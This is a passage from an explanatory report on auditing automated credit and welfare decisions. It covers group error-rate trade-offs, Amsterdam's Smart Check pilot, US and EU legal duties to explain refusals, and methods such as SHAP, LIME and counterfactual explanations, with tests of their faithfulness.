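| True positive rate | 52.5% | 65.0% | 59.5% | 44.2% |
| Precision | 40.0% | 40.0% | 35.3% | 50.0% |

Repayers now face the same risk of refusal in both groups. The lender's total cost, counting 4 for each missed default and 1 for each wrong refusal, rises from 2,500 to 2,690. Precision is no longer equal between the groups, and the gap in true positive rates has reversed and grown.

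The main objection is that the lender treats people with the same risk differently. An applicant from B with a score of 0.25 gets a loan, while an applicant from A with a score of 0.18 does not. If the groups are defined by race or sex, an American lender would probably violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination on those grounds. The extra loans also hurt some people in group B, since 125 of the 445 additional borrowers default, which damages their finances.

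The argument for separate thresholds is that under a single threshold, people in group B who would repay are refused more often because people who resemble them on paper default. That is hard to call fair to them, even if it is accurate on average. The argument is much stronger when calibration fails. If group B's applicants with a score of 0.20 default only 13% of the time, a common threshold already holds them to a stricter standard, and an adjustment would treat equal risks equally. An auditor should therefore check calibration within each group before treating a common threshold as neutral.

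Some developers intervene while fitting the classifier instead. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, analysed 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. A logistic regression that left out all sensitive characteristics still produced favourable decisions for a marginalised group at only 0.67 times the rate for others. A neural network was more accurate, but its ratio was 0.58. Giving some training cases more weight than others raised the ratio to 0.85 and reduced accuracy slightly, by 1.1 points of AUC (the probability, in percent, that a random defaulter scores above a random repayer). This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from one lender and concerns only the ratio of favourable decisions. The arithmetic above still applies to a lender that closes that gap, so an auditor would still want to see how the reweighting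 changed the error rates and calibration.

### People whose outcomes nobody knows

Unlike the invented table, a real lender's records would show outcomes for only the 8,500 people it accepted. From those records, an auditor could calculate that 96.5% of the people accepted from group A repaid, compared with 93.1% from group B. The auditor could not calculate precision, the true positive rate or the false positive rate, because all three depend on whether the 1,500 rejected applicants would have repaid.

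Without assumptions about whether refused applicants would have repaid, the auditor can only set limits on each group's false positive rate. If all of them would have defaulted, the rate would be zero in both groups. If all of them would have repaid, it would be 9.0% in group A (525 out of 5,810) and 25.7% in group B (975 out of 3,790). These ranges overlap, so the auditor cannot tell from the records alone which group has the higher rate.

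Three kinds of evidence can narrow the ranges:

- Some refused applicants borrow elsewhere, and their credit files show whether they repaid. But another lender saw something acceptable in them, and may have charged a different rate, so they are unlikely to be typical.
- The auditor can extrapolate from accepted applicants with scores just under 0.20. This works reasonably well for someone who scored 0.21 and badly for someone who scored 0.60.
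- The lender can accept a random sample of the people it would normally refuse.

The lender can avoid guesswork only by accepting some applicants at random. If it accepted 150 of the 1,500 this way, about 90 would repay and 60 would default, which would put the share who repay at 60%, give or take 8 points. At its usual costs, the lender would lose 60 × 4 − 90 × 1 = 150 units, about 6% of what its errors already cost. The results for each group would be less certain, with margins of roughly 13 points for A and 10 for B. Repeating the trial every year would give auditors evidence they could not reconstruct later.

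The classifier's own scores cannot replace the missing outcomes of refused applicants. An auditor who assumes that 40% of these applicants would have defaulted because their scores average 0.40 has assumed the accuracy that the audit was supposed to test.

### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

Even complete outcome data can mislead if the recorded outcome is not what the decision is about. Obermeyer and colleagues studied an American health-care algorithm that predicted costs instead of medical need. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes the model as "competently predicting the wrong thing" and reports that a closer measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

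An auditor who compared its scores with actual costs could have found it accurate for every group. The fault appears only when the auditor uses an independent measure of need, such as the number of chronic illnesses, to check whether people with equal scores are equally sick. For the lender, the corresponding check is to recount the errors under another definition of default. Suppose the lender counts any late payment as a default, and many people in group B get their wages a few days after the instalment is due. Some of their 600 "defaults" would then cost the lender almost nothing, and counting only unpaid debts could shrink the difference in base rates that produces the whole gap.

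Ragnedda and Ruiu want every audit to record who chose the target, which alternatives they considered and why the proxy stands for the real aim.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare algorithm

Amsterdam took more care over these questions than most public bodies, and published enough for outsiders to follow what happened. Its system, Smart Check, scored welfare applications and sent those above 0.56 to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit people's homes. The city meant it to replace the caseworkers who chose which applications to investigate, and to find more errors while investigating fewer people.

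According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city fitted the model to 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and number of addresses, but not gender, nationality or age.

The city first tested the model for bias in May 2022, on applications that had already been through the normal process. Staff rechecked the flagged cases with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives several measures for the original model:

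| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants when judged by its false positive rate, but harder on Dutch applicants when judged by precision, because a larger share of the Dutch applicants it flagged had done nothing wrong. The figures imply base rates of about 47% and 60% for the two groups, so some conflict between measures like these was unavoidable.

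The city chose to equalise the share of each group's applicants who were wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The table shows that non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged under the city's measure, but 70% more likely under the false positive rate. The city's measure divides by everyone in the group, including those whose applications did warrant investigation, so it understates the risk to an honest applicant in a group with a high recorded base rate.

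#### Correcting the model

Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. To correct this, the city reweighted the training data. It gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less among past cases that had warranted investigation, and did the reverse among cases that had not. The refitted model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of both groups.

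The correction worsened other disparities. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap also widened.

The city also tested its caseworkers, which is unusual. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, whereas the original model was more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch applicants. This comparison was necessary to judge whether the model would make the existing process better or worse.

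#### The pilot and its end

From June to August 2023 the corrected model screened all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. In the Dutch government's algorithm register, the city listed equal treatment among the pilot's advantages and pointed to its bias analysis. But in the pilot, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations went up, while the chance that an investigation found something barely changed. In late November 2023 the city announced that it was shelving the system.

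The excess of investigations probably arose because more than half the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. If the true base rate were 7% and nothing else had changed, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real probability of about 9%. A higher threshold could have corrected the excess.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The weights corrected a pattern in old cases that may not have held for new applicants. Chance may also have contributed. If 10% of men and 12.2% of women were wrongly flagged, an auditor would need about 3,200 people of each sex to detect the difference reliably, which is a lot for three months of applications. Either way, the bias test passed before launch did not reliably show how the system would behave in use.

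The labels were a more serious weakness, because they recorded what past investigators had concluded, and the city admitted that labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If investigators had been quicker to find fault with some groups, that bias would distort every error rate in the table.

The Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients, objected to scoring applicants at all. It wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop, and it called the algorithm disproportionate given that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Correcting the model's error rates would not have resolved this objection.

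Auditors can also measure group error rates without seeing individual records, as journalists did in Amsterdam. Privacy law prevented the city from handing over the records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned error tables for eight ways of dividing applicants. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, however, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

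### What American credit rules no longer require

In the United States, a gap like the one between the lender's groups has lost much of its legal weight. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the regulations under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Its 2026 final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, removes the "effects test", also known as disparate impact. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

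Under the old effects test, a neutral practice could be illegal if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender meant no harm. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it served a legitimate business need that less disparate means could not reasonably meet as well. The new text prohibits neutral criteria only when they are proxies for a protected characteristic, "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people on that basis. The CFPB also deleted the effects test from its commentary on credit scoring systems.

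Under this Act as changed, refusal rates of 8.8% and 24.4% no longer put the lender under pressure to justify its rule. The lender also no longer has a duty to look for a less disparate alternative, such as another classifier that predicts defaults equally well and refuses fewer people in group B. Since many equally good classifiers usually exist, this search was probably the most useful part of the test for applicants.

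The auditor can still calculate every error rate, but must now look for intent to establish a violation of the Act, for example in developers' reasons for choosing an input. Statistics may help prove intent. Commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that statistical imbalances alone could not prove it, but the agency left that question to the courts. The CFPB also declined to say whether lenders may keep estimating applicants' demographics to check their own compliance. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports that the agency itself will no longer use disparate-impact analysis under the Act.

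The CFPB's argument is mainly textual. The Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, but it lacks the language about a practice's effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other civil rights laws. The agency also worries that lenders who fear liability will adjust their policies by race to balance the results, and that doing so could be unconstitutional. Opponents answer that Congress meant the test to apply and that regulators and courts accepted it for decades. Many of them told the CFPB that intent is especially hard to prove when a model makes the decision. That last point is persuasive for the systems described here, because a classifier can reproduce a disparity that nobody designed or noticed.

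Other laws still make the comparison worthwhile. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* explains that disparate-impact claims remain available under the Fair Housing Act for mortgages and other housing credit, and under some state laws for other loans. Regulation B's record-keeping requirements are unchanged, so the evidence should still be available.

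The rule may not survive. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to strike it down. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second challenge on 29 October 2026. If the rule is struck down, a lender that stopped measuring its error rates by group in July could be held to the old test for that period.

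## What reasons the law requires for the person affected

The 2026 changes to Regulation B kept the requirement that lenders tell refused applicants why they were turned down. The notice giving those reasons may be the only account of the decision an applicant receives, so it matters whether they can use it to spot a mistake or challenge the refusal. American law requires a short list of reasons, while EU law requires an explanation of how the system used the person's data. Under either, an applicant who scored 0.23 could receive a lawful answer without learning that the lender refuses anyone who scores 0.20 or higher.

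### Adverse action notices in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a lender that refuses a loan must send an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days, that gives its reasons or explains how to get them. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) explains that each reason must be specific, be one of the principal reasons, and accurately describe "the factors actually considered or scored". Under Regulation B, a lender can't simply tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. It has to name a factor, such as existing debts.

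The CFPB circular gives the example of a lender whose algorithm rejects an applicant because of their profession. Stating the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably not be lawful, even if the lender saw the profession as a guide to future earnings. A lender also may not tick the nearest box on the CFPB's sample form when the real reason isn't listed. But it doesn't have to explain how a factor affected the decision. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short.

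The commentary also describes two ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to choose the principal reasons. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with an average for that factor and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. One method uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the minimum passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants. The commentary accepts any other method that produces substantially similar results.

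Suppose the invented lender's classifier is a four-factor scorecard where more points mean less risk. The lowest passing total is 139, which corresponds to a score just under 0.20. The applicant who scored 0.23 has 121 points.

| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 45 | 35 | 55 |
| Existing debts | 20 | 36 | 50 |
| Payment record | 16 | 22 | 85 |
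| Length of credit history | 40 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 121 | 141 | 250 |

The applicant falls furthest behind on existing debts (16 points) and length of credit history (8 points) when compared with people who barely passed, and on payment record (69 points) and existing debts (30 points) when compared with all applicants. Many people near the pass mark have missed payments too, so a poor payment record doesn't set this applicant apart from them. A lender that gives two reasons could therefore lawfully send either of two different notices about the same refusal. The comparison with people who barely passed is more useful to someone who wants to qualify next time. An auditor should ask which comparison the lender uses and whether it has ever switched.

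The CFPB issued two circulars applying these rules to complex models. In the 2022 circular, it stated that a lender is not excused from giving reasons because it doesn't understand its own algorithm well enough to give them. The CFPB has since archived both circulars, and its page for the 2023 one doesn't explain why. Archiving them has little legal effect, because they were policy statements that imposed no requirements of their own, and the duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the Act and the regulation. Lenders may still take the archiving as a sign that the agency will enforce the duty less strictly.

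The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that refuses someone partly because of a credit report to disclose any credit score it used. The lender must also disclose the key factors that lowered the score, generally no more than four. The applicant still does not learn what score was needed to pass.

### A refused €10 phone contract

The leading European case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a contract costing €10 a month to a woman called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough.

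Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything it hadn't already told CK. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against it. The agency had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data were weighted equally, but this did not let her understand how it had calculated the score. The ruling became final and the agency disclosed nothing more, but the City of Vienna, the enforcing authority, rejected her request to enforce it.

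CK turned to Vienna's administrative court, which asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert listed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The agency would also have to give her a list of the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court had good reason to want a check, because the information CK had received showed very good credit standing, yet she had actually been assessed as unable to pay €10 a month.

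The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much explanation the GDPR requires. Article 15 entitles people subject to an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU held that this gives them a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Operators must explain even complex systems, but neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

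The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell the person the extent to which different data would have changed the result. The invented lender might write to its applicant: "Your missed payment raised your estimated risk from 0.17 to 0.23. Without it, we would have given you the loan."

An applicant could understand that letter but could not verify it. The expert's list would have allowed verification, at least by another expert, but few applicants could have understood it. The CJEU prioritised intelligibility and left much of the checking to other means. CK could use her general right of access to obtain the data and the profile that the agency had actually sent to the operator. The agency had to explain any difference between that profile and the result she had been given.

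A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The judgment therefore ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. German law had been more protective of credit agencies. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated the score formula, its weights and its comparison groups as trade secrets (Blasek, 2025).

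### Orders and limits after the judgment

Three months later, Austria's Federal Administrative Court applied the judgment in another person's case, which had begun with a complaint in 2018. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* (2025), the credit agency had said that it held no specific scores for the complainant. During the proceedings, it emerged that the agency had sent companies scores in 2016 and 2018 that indicated very good creditworthiness. The court rejected the agency's trade secrecy claim because, despite repeated requests, the agency had not identified the secret information or submitted it for review. The agency had four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

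In a letter in March, the Austrian data protection authority had already warned the credit agencies' trade body that a general description of scoring would probably not suffice, that answers must deal with the individual's own case, and that violations could lead to fines (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025).

The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) enforced this standard in September against the credit agency KSV1870. A man had applied to an energy supplier through an agent and received, within a minute, one email welcoming him as a customer and another refusing him because of his credit rating. KSV1870 later explained that each variable in its score could have a positive, negative or neutral effect. The authority called this explanation trivial, since no other effect is conceivable. It ordered KSV1870 to disclose which of his data it had used, the mathematical and statistical principles behind the score, and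 how each input influenced the result. KSV1870 also had to describe, in terms an average person could understand, how the score could affect the contract.

The energy supplier had to meet the same standard because the authority found that the supplier had also made an automated decision, a point the SCHUFA judgment had left open. The authority accepted that the automation was lawful because it was necessary for handling up to 10,000 applications a month. The authority's decision was open to appeal when issued.

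Courts have also limited who can demand an explanation. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), considered the case of a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. The lower court had found that a bad score could lead the company to refuse a customer payment by instalments or invoice, but it had not established what happened to him. The higher court overturned the ruling because the right to an explanation depends on a concrete decision that significantly affected the person. The German appeal court OLG Nürnberg likewise held in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) that a merely possible influence is not enough. Someone with a refusal letter can usually meet this test, but someone who only suspects that a score has counted against them may not.

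### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right may not apply when a human reviewer takes a real part in the decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more of those cases because it applies to decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, whether or not they are fully automated. The affected person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The invented lender would have to give an applicant this explanation even if a loan officer had seriously considered the file.

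Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person the right to an explanation of a decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. Annex III's entry on credit excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. EU or national law can create further exceptions, and Article 86 does not apply where EU law already provides the same right, as the GDPR does for many fully automated decisions.

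The starting date of Article 86 is open to argument. The 2026 amendment postponed the requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, but Article 86 is in a different chapter, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An applicant could therefore argue that the right already exists, while a lender could reply that no Annex III system counts as high-risk until the postponed classification rules apply. Until a court decides, only the December 2027 date is safe to rely on.

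### California's rules from January 2027

California's privacy regulations give people similar rights against businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about lending, housing, education, work or health care. These businesses must notify people beforehand, let them opt out in some circumstances, and explain on request how the technology processed their information and how they used its output. Businesses already using such technology must comply by 1 January 2027.

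The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a human reviewer understands the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. Businesses may also withhold trade secrets without submitting them to a court or regulator, a step the CJEU requires.

The biggest gap for a refused borrower is that the underlying privacy statute exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. That Act covers much of what lenders collect from personal loan applicants, so a Californian refused by the invented lender would probably still depend mainly on the federal notices.

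### Whether the applicant learns the threshold

None of these laws expressly entitles the applicant to know the threshold.

| Legal duty | Applicant's own score | Threshold | Distance from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Required if the lender used a credit score and a credit report contributed to the refusal | Not required | Not required |
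| GDPR, Article 15 | Available as personal data | Not expressly required | Possibly, as the change in data that would have altered the result |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Not expressly required | Arguably a main element of the decision | Not expressly required |
| California's rules | May form part of the explanation | Not expressly required | Not expressly required |

The CJEU's suggestion comes closest to revealing how far a person's score was from the threshold, but it works poorly when one company calculates the score and another sets the threshold. A credit agency can tell an applicant that paying off a debt would have lowered the score from 0.23 to 0.18, but it can't say whether the loan would then have been approved unless it knows the lender's threshold. The KSV1870 decision partly addresses this problem by also requiring an explanation from the company that refused the customer, though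 the authority's list of requirements does not mention the threshold.

#### The case for telling applicants

An applicant needs to know the threshold to judge whether a correction is worth pursuing. Suppose two people receive refusal notices that give identical reasons, and each learns that a missed payment wrongly recorded in their file added 0.05 to their score. Removing the error would reverse the refusal for the person who scored 0.23, but not for the person who scored 0.60.

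Disclosure would also expose some faults that applicants can't otherwise see. If the threshold is 0.20, someone refused with a score of 0.19 could show that the lender had broken its own rule. People refused in the same month could compare letters and find that the lender had used different thresholds for them. Applicants could also ask why the lender considers a missed default four times as bad as a wrong refusal, which is what a threshold of 0.20 implies.

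#### The case against

Lenders worry that applicants will manipulate their scores. Someone could move a debt to a relative for a month before applying, which lowers the score without lowering the risk. If enough people did this, applicants with a score of 0.19 would default more than 19% of the time, and the lender would have to tighten its rule. But applicants can do this only if they know that debts count, which they may already learn from a Regulation B notice. If they also knew the threshold, they would learn only how much debt to move. Some apparent manipulation is also harmless, since a person who really pays off a debt has probably become a better risk.

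The objection is much stronger for fraud checks. An organised group that submits hundreds of false benefit claims could use the threshold and a few returned scores to keep its other claims just below it. For these checks, it makes sense to give the threshold to a regulator or independent auditor but not to claimants.

Trade secrecy is a better argument for protecting the formula than for protecting the threshold. If the lender used logistic regression with 12 inputs, 13 applicants who pooled their inputs and exact scores could usually solve for all 12 weights and the constant. Publishing the threshold would not help them. It would show competitors how much risk the lender accepts, which has some commercial value, but the threshold changes with the lender's budget and seems much less valuable than a scoring method that took years to develop.

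Telling applicants the threshold can also mislead them. An applicant who scored 0.21 may apply again next week, unaware that the estimate is uncertain or that another rule would have led to a refusal anyway. The lender can deal with this by listing any other rule that applied and explaining that its threshold may change. For ordinary credit, that is a modest burden, and the reasons for telling refused applicants their score and the threshold outweigh the reasons for withholding the threshold.

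## Computing the reasons for one decision and testing them

A lender has to work out its reasons before it can disclose them, and its choice of method can change which reason comes first. Suppose its classifier is a logistic regression with three inputs, which first computes the log-odds of default, z:

z = −2.6 + 0.9 × missed payments + 1.2 × share of credit used − 0.1 × years at address

An applicant has missed one payment, uses 80% of their available credit, and has lived at the same address for two years. Their z is −2.6 + 0.9 + 0.96 − 0.2 = −0.94, which converts to a score of 1 / (1 + e^0.94) = 0.28, so the lender refuses the loan. The cutoff score of 0.20 corresponds to z = −1.39, so the applicant missed approval by about 0.45 in z.

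### Two baselines, two main reasons

An attribution needs a baseline, a set of values to compare the applicant with. In this model, each input contributes its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline value. The baseline could be the average of all the lender's applicants or of those it only just approved.

| Input | This applicant | Average applicant | Contribution | Average just-approved applicant | Contribution |
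|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Share of credit used | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Years at address | 2 | 6 | 0.40 | 2 | 0 |
| Log-odds, z | −0.94 | −2.45 | 1.51 | −1.39 | 0.45 |

The main reason is missed payments in the first comparison and credit use in the second. Both calculations are correct, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's commentary accepts both comparisons. But the average applicant scores 0.08, so 1.06 of the 1.51 is the distance from the average up to the threshold. Dividing up the whole 1.51 explains why this applicant is riskier than average, while the reasons for the lender's refusal come from dividing up only the 0.45 above the threshold.

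Comparing a refused applicant with the average cannot explain the refusal if the applicant scored above the average. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) describes a model that predicts approval from German credit records, with a threshold of 0.74. The average outcome was 0.70, and the model refused 189 applicants who scored between 0.70 and 0.74. The study compared these applicants with the top quarter of applicants instead.

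An auditor who learns only that a lender compares refused applicants with people who narrowly passed doesn't yet know the baseline, because those people can differ a great deal from one another. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit files and refused the riskiest fifth. One refused applicant had a serious late payment from the month before and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. When they compared this applicant with 50 random applicants who had narrowly passed, late payments contributed 1.87 to the gap in log-odds and revolving credit contributed −0.07. They then used the 50 narrow passes whose files the model treated most like the applicant's. These people all had late payments too, but on average they used only 27% of their limits. The contribution of late payments fell to 0.61, and revolving credit became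 the main reason at 1.14. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the switch was unusually large.

### Changes that would reverse the refusal

A counterfactual explanation doesn't need a baseline. Any one of these changes would have got the applicant the loan:

- using less than 42.8% of their credit;
- having no missed payment, which gives a score of 0.14;
- living at the same address for another four and a half years.

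Rounding can also make the advice fail. If the lender advised the applicant to cut credit use to 43%, the new score would be 0.2004 and the lender would refuse again.

The applicant can pay down a card but can't undo a missed payment. If the missed payment is somebody else's, however, removing it is the more useful change to know about, because correcting the file would be enough to get the loan. An applicant who saw only the comparison with just-approved people could easily overlook this, because that comparison gives missed payments a contribution of only 0.09. The figure is low because people who narrowly passed had nearly as many missed payments.

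Attributions are a poor substitute for counterfactuals. In the second comparison, credit use accounts for four-fifths of the gap (0.36 of 0.45). But if the applicant cut credit use to 50%, the average among just-approved people, the score would still be 0.21.

### Shapley values

With three weights to read, nobody needs special software. A classifier made of hundreds of decision trees has no single weight for credit use, because the effect of one input depends on the others. The usual answer borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. SHAP, a widely used family of methods, treats the inputs as the players:

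1. Set every input to its baseline value.
2. Put the inputs in some order, switch them one at a time to the applicant's values, and record how far the output moves at each switch.
3. Repeat this for every possible order and average each input's movements.

As a formula, with d inputs, the share of input j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have the applicant's values. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out j, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j.

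Suppose we change the inputs of the three-input model one at a time from the average applicant's values to this applicant's. The order affects how much each input adds to the score, but not how much it adds to the log-odds. Missed payments raise the score by 6.0 percentage points if we change them first and by 10.9 if we change them last. Averaged over all six orders, missed payments contribute 8.4 points, credit use 6.4 and years at address 5.4. Together these make up the 20-point difference between the two scores.

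This averaging deals sensibly with overlapping inputs. Suppose a model adds a penalty when either of two entries shows a late payment, and both do. A method that removed inputs one at a time would give both entries zero, because the remaining one would still trigger the penalty. Shapley values give each entry half the penalty.

The exact calculation needs 2ᵈ outputs for each baseline, where d is the number of inputs or groups of inputs. That is 64 outputs for the six groups that Sudjianto and Burakov used, but about 10⁹⁵ for Rotterdam's 315 inputs. KernelSHAP shortens the calculation by sampling the possible sets of inputs, and TreeSHAP does so by using the structure of decision trees. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, for example, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ran KernelSHAP with 100 training cases as the baseline and 500 sampled sets.

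Users also have to decide what it means for an input to be absent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the main options. The software can insert one fixed baseline value. It can draw values from other people's files without regard to the rest of the applicant's record. Or it can draw only from people who share the applicant's known values, which makes v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The last two options generally give different results unless the inputs are independent.

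Free draws can create impossible combinations of inputs, such as a $4,000 balance on a $5,000 limit with 20% credit use. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this inconsistency by replacing balance, limit and credit use together. Restricted draws keep the combinations realistic, but they can assign a large share to an input the model never uses if that input is correlated with one the model does use.

Shapley values explain the difference between the applicant's output and the baseline's. They explain the crossing of the threshold only if the baseline is close to it. Researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed a version for refusal notices in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). It groups related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise, compares the applicant with an approved profile, and picks the factors with the largest shares.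 In their illustration, this profile has a favourable value, at the 75th percentile, for every input. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the profile should be near the threshold because a notice should show applicants where they fell short of the standard for approval.

Shanklin and colleagues also give an example in which the Wells Fargo method misses the most useful reasons. A short credit history and high credit use together raise an applicant's log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method splits the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Correcting the credit-use entry alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors,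 but the notice would not prompt the applicant to check that entry, even if it were wrong.

### Local surrogate models

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, imitates the complicated model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single applicant:

1. Create many artificial applicants by making small random changes to the real one.
2. Score each of them with the classifier.
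3. Give more weight to those who most resemble the real applicant.
4. Fit a linear regression to the scores and report its coefficients as the explanation.

The regression chooses the coefficients w that minimise

Σ πᵢ × [ f(xᵢ) − (w₀ + w·xᵢ) ]² + λ‖w‖²

where f(xᵢ) is the classifier's output for artificial applicant i, πᵢ is that applicant's weight, and λ discourages large coefficients. The user has to choose λ, the size of the neighbourhood and often the number of inputs to report.

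LIME would recover coefficients close to 0.9, 1.2 and −0.1 if applied to the log-odds of the three-input model. The coefficient for credit use, 1.2, is the largest only because one unit means going from no credit used to all of it. If the lender recorded credit use in percentage points, the coefficient would be 0.012. The inputs need to be on a common scale before their coefficients can be used to rank them.

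LIME assumes that the classifier is approximately linear near the applicant. It explains how small changes would affect the score, and it doesn't take the threshold into account unless the user fits the regression to decisions instead of scores and includes neighbours on both sides of the threshold. Because LIME samples neighbours at random, two runs can give different coefficients. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found LIME less stable than SHAP in its comparison. LIME also needed more computing time than model-specific versions of SHAP, because it draws a new sample and fits a new regression for every case.

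### Searching for counterfactuals

For a complicated model, software has to search for counterfactuals. It looks for the altered applicant x′ that minimises the distance d(x, x′) from the real applicant x, subject to f(x′) < t. A typical search has four steps:

1. List the inputs that may change and the direction each can take. Age can't fall, for example.
2. Choose a measure of distance that makes a change in one input comparable with a change in another.
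3. Alter the inputs, rescore the result, and keep the versions that fall below the threshold.
4. Reduce the changes for as long as the decision stays reversed.

Finding the smallest change that would reverse the decision explains the crossing of the threshold by construction, but the result depends on how distance is measured. The applicant could cut credit use by 38 percentage points now, or wait a year at the same address and cut it by 29. To decide which change is smaller, we need to know how many percentage points a year's wait is worth, and the model contains no information about that.

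A search also treats the inputs as if people could change each one separately. Someone who pays off a credit card by borrowing from another lender lowers one input but may raise another. *Rational Shapley Values* cites earlier work showing that advice on how to get a different decision requires causal information, which a classifier fitted to past cases doesn't supply.

### Checking an explanation against the model

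An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model behaved in the case being explained. A convincing reason may not be faithful, and whoever supplies an explanation can falsify it. An auditor should therefore rerun the classifier instead of judging whether the reasons seem sensible. Shanklin and colleagues express eight published tests of faithfulness in a shared set of terms and show that three of the best known can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful.

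| Test | What it measures | Formula | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | How far the score falls without the named inputs | s(x) − s(x without R) | Higher |
| Sufficiency | How far the score falls when only the named inputs remain | s(x) − s(x with only R) | Lower |
| Infidelity | How badly the attributions predict changes in the score | E[(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²] | Lower |

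Here s is the score in favour of the decision, R is the set of inputs named in the explanation, φ is the list of attributions, and I is a random change to the inputs.

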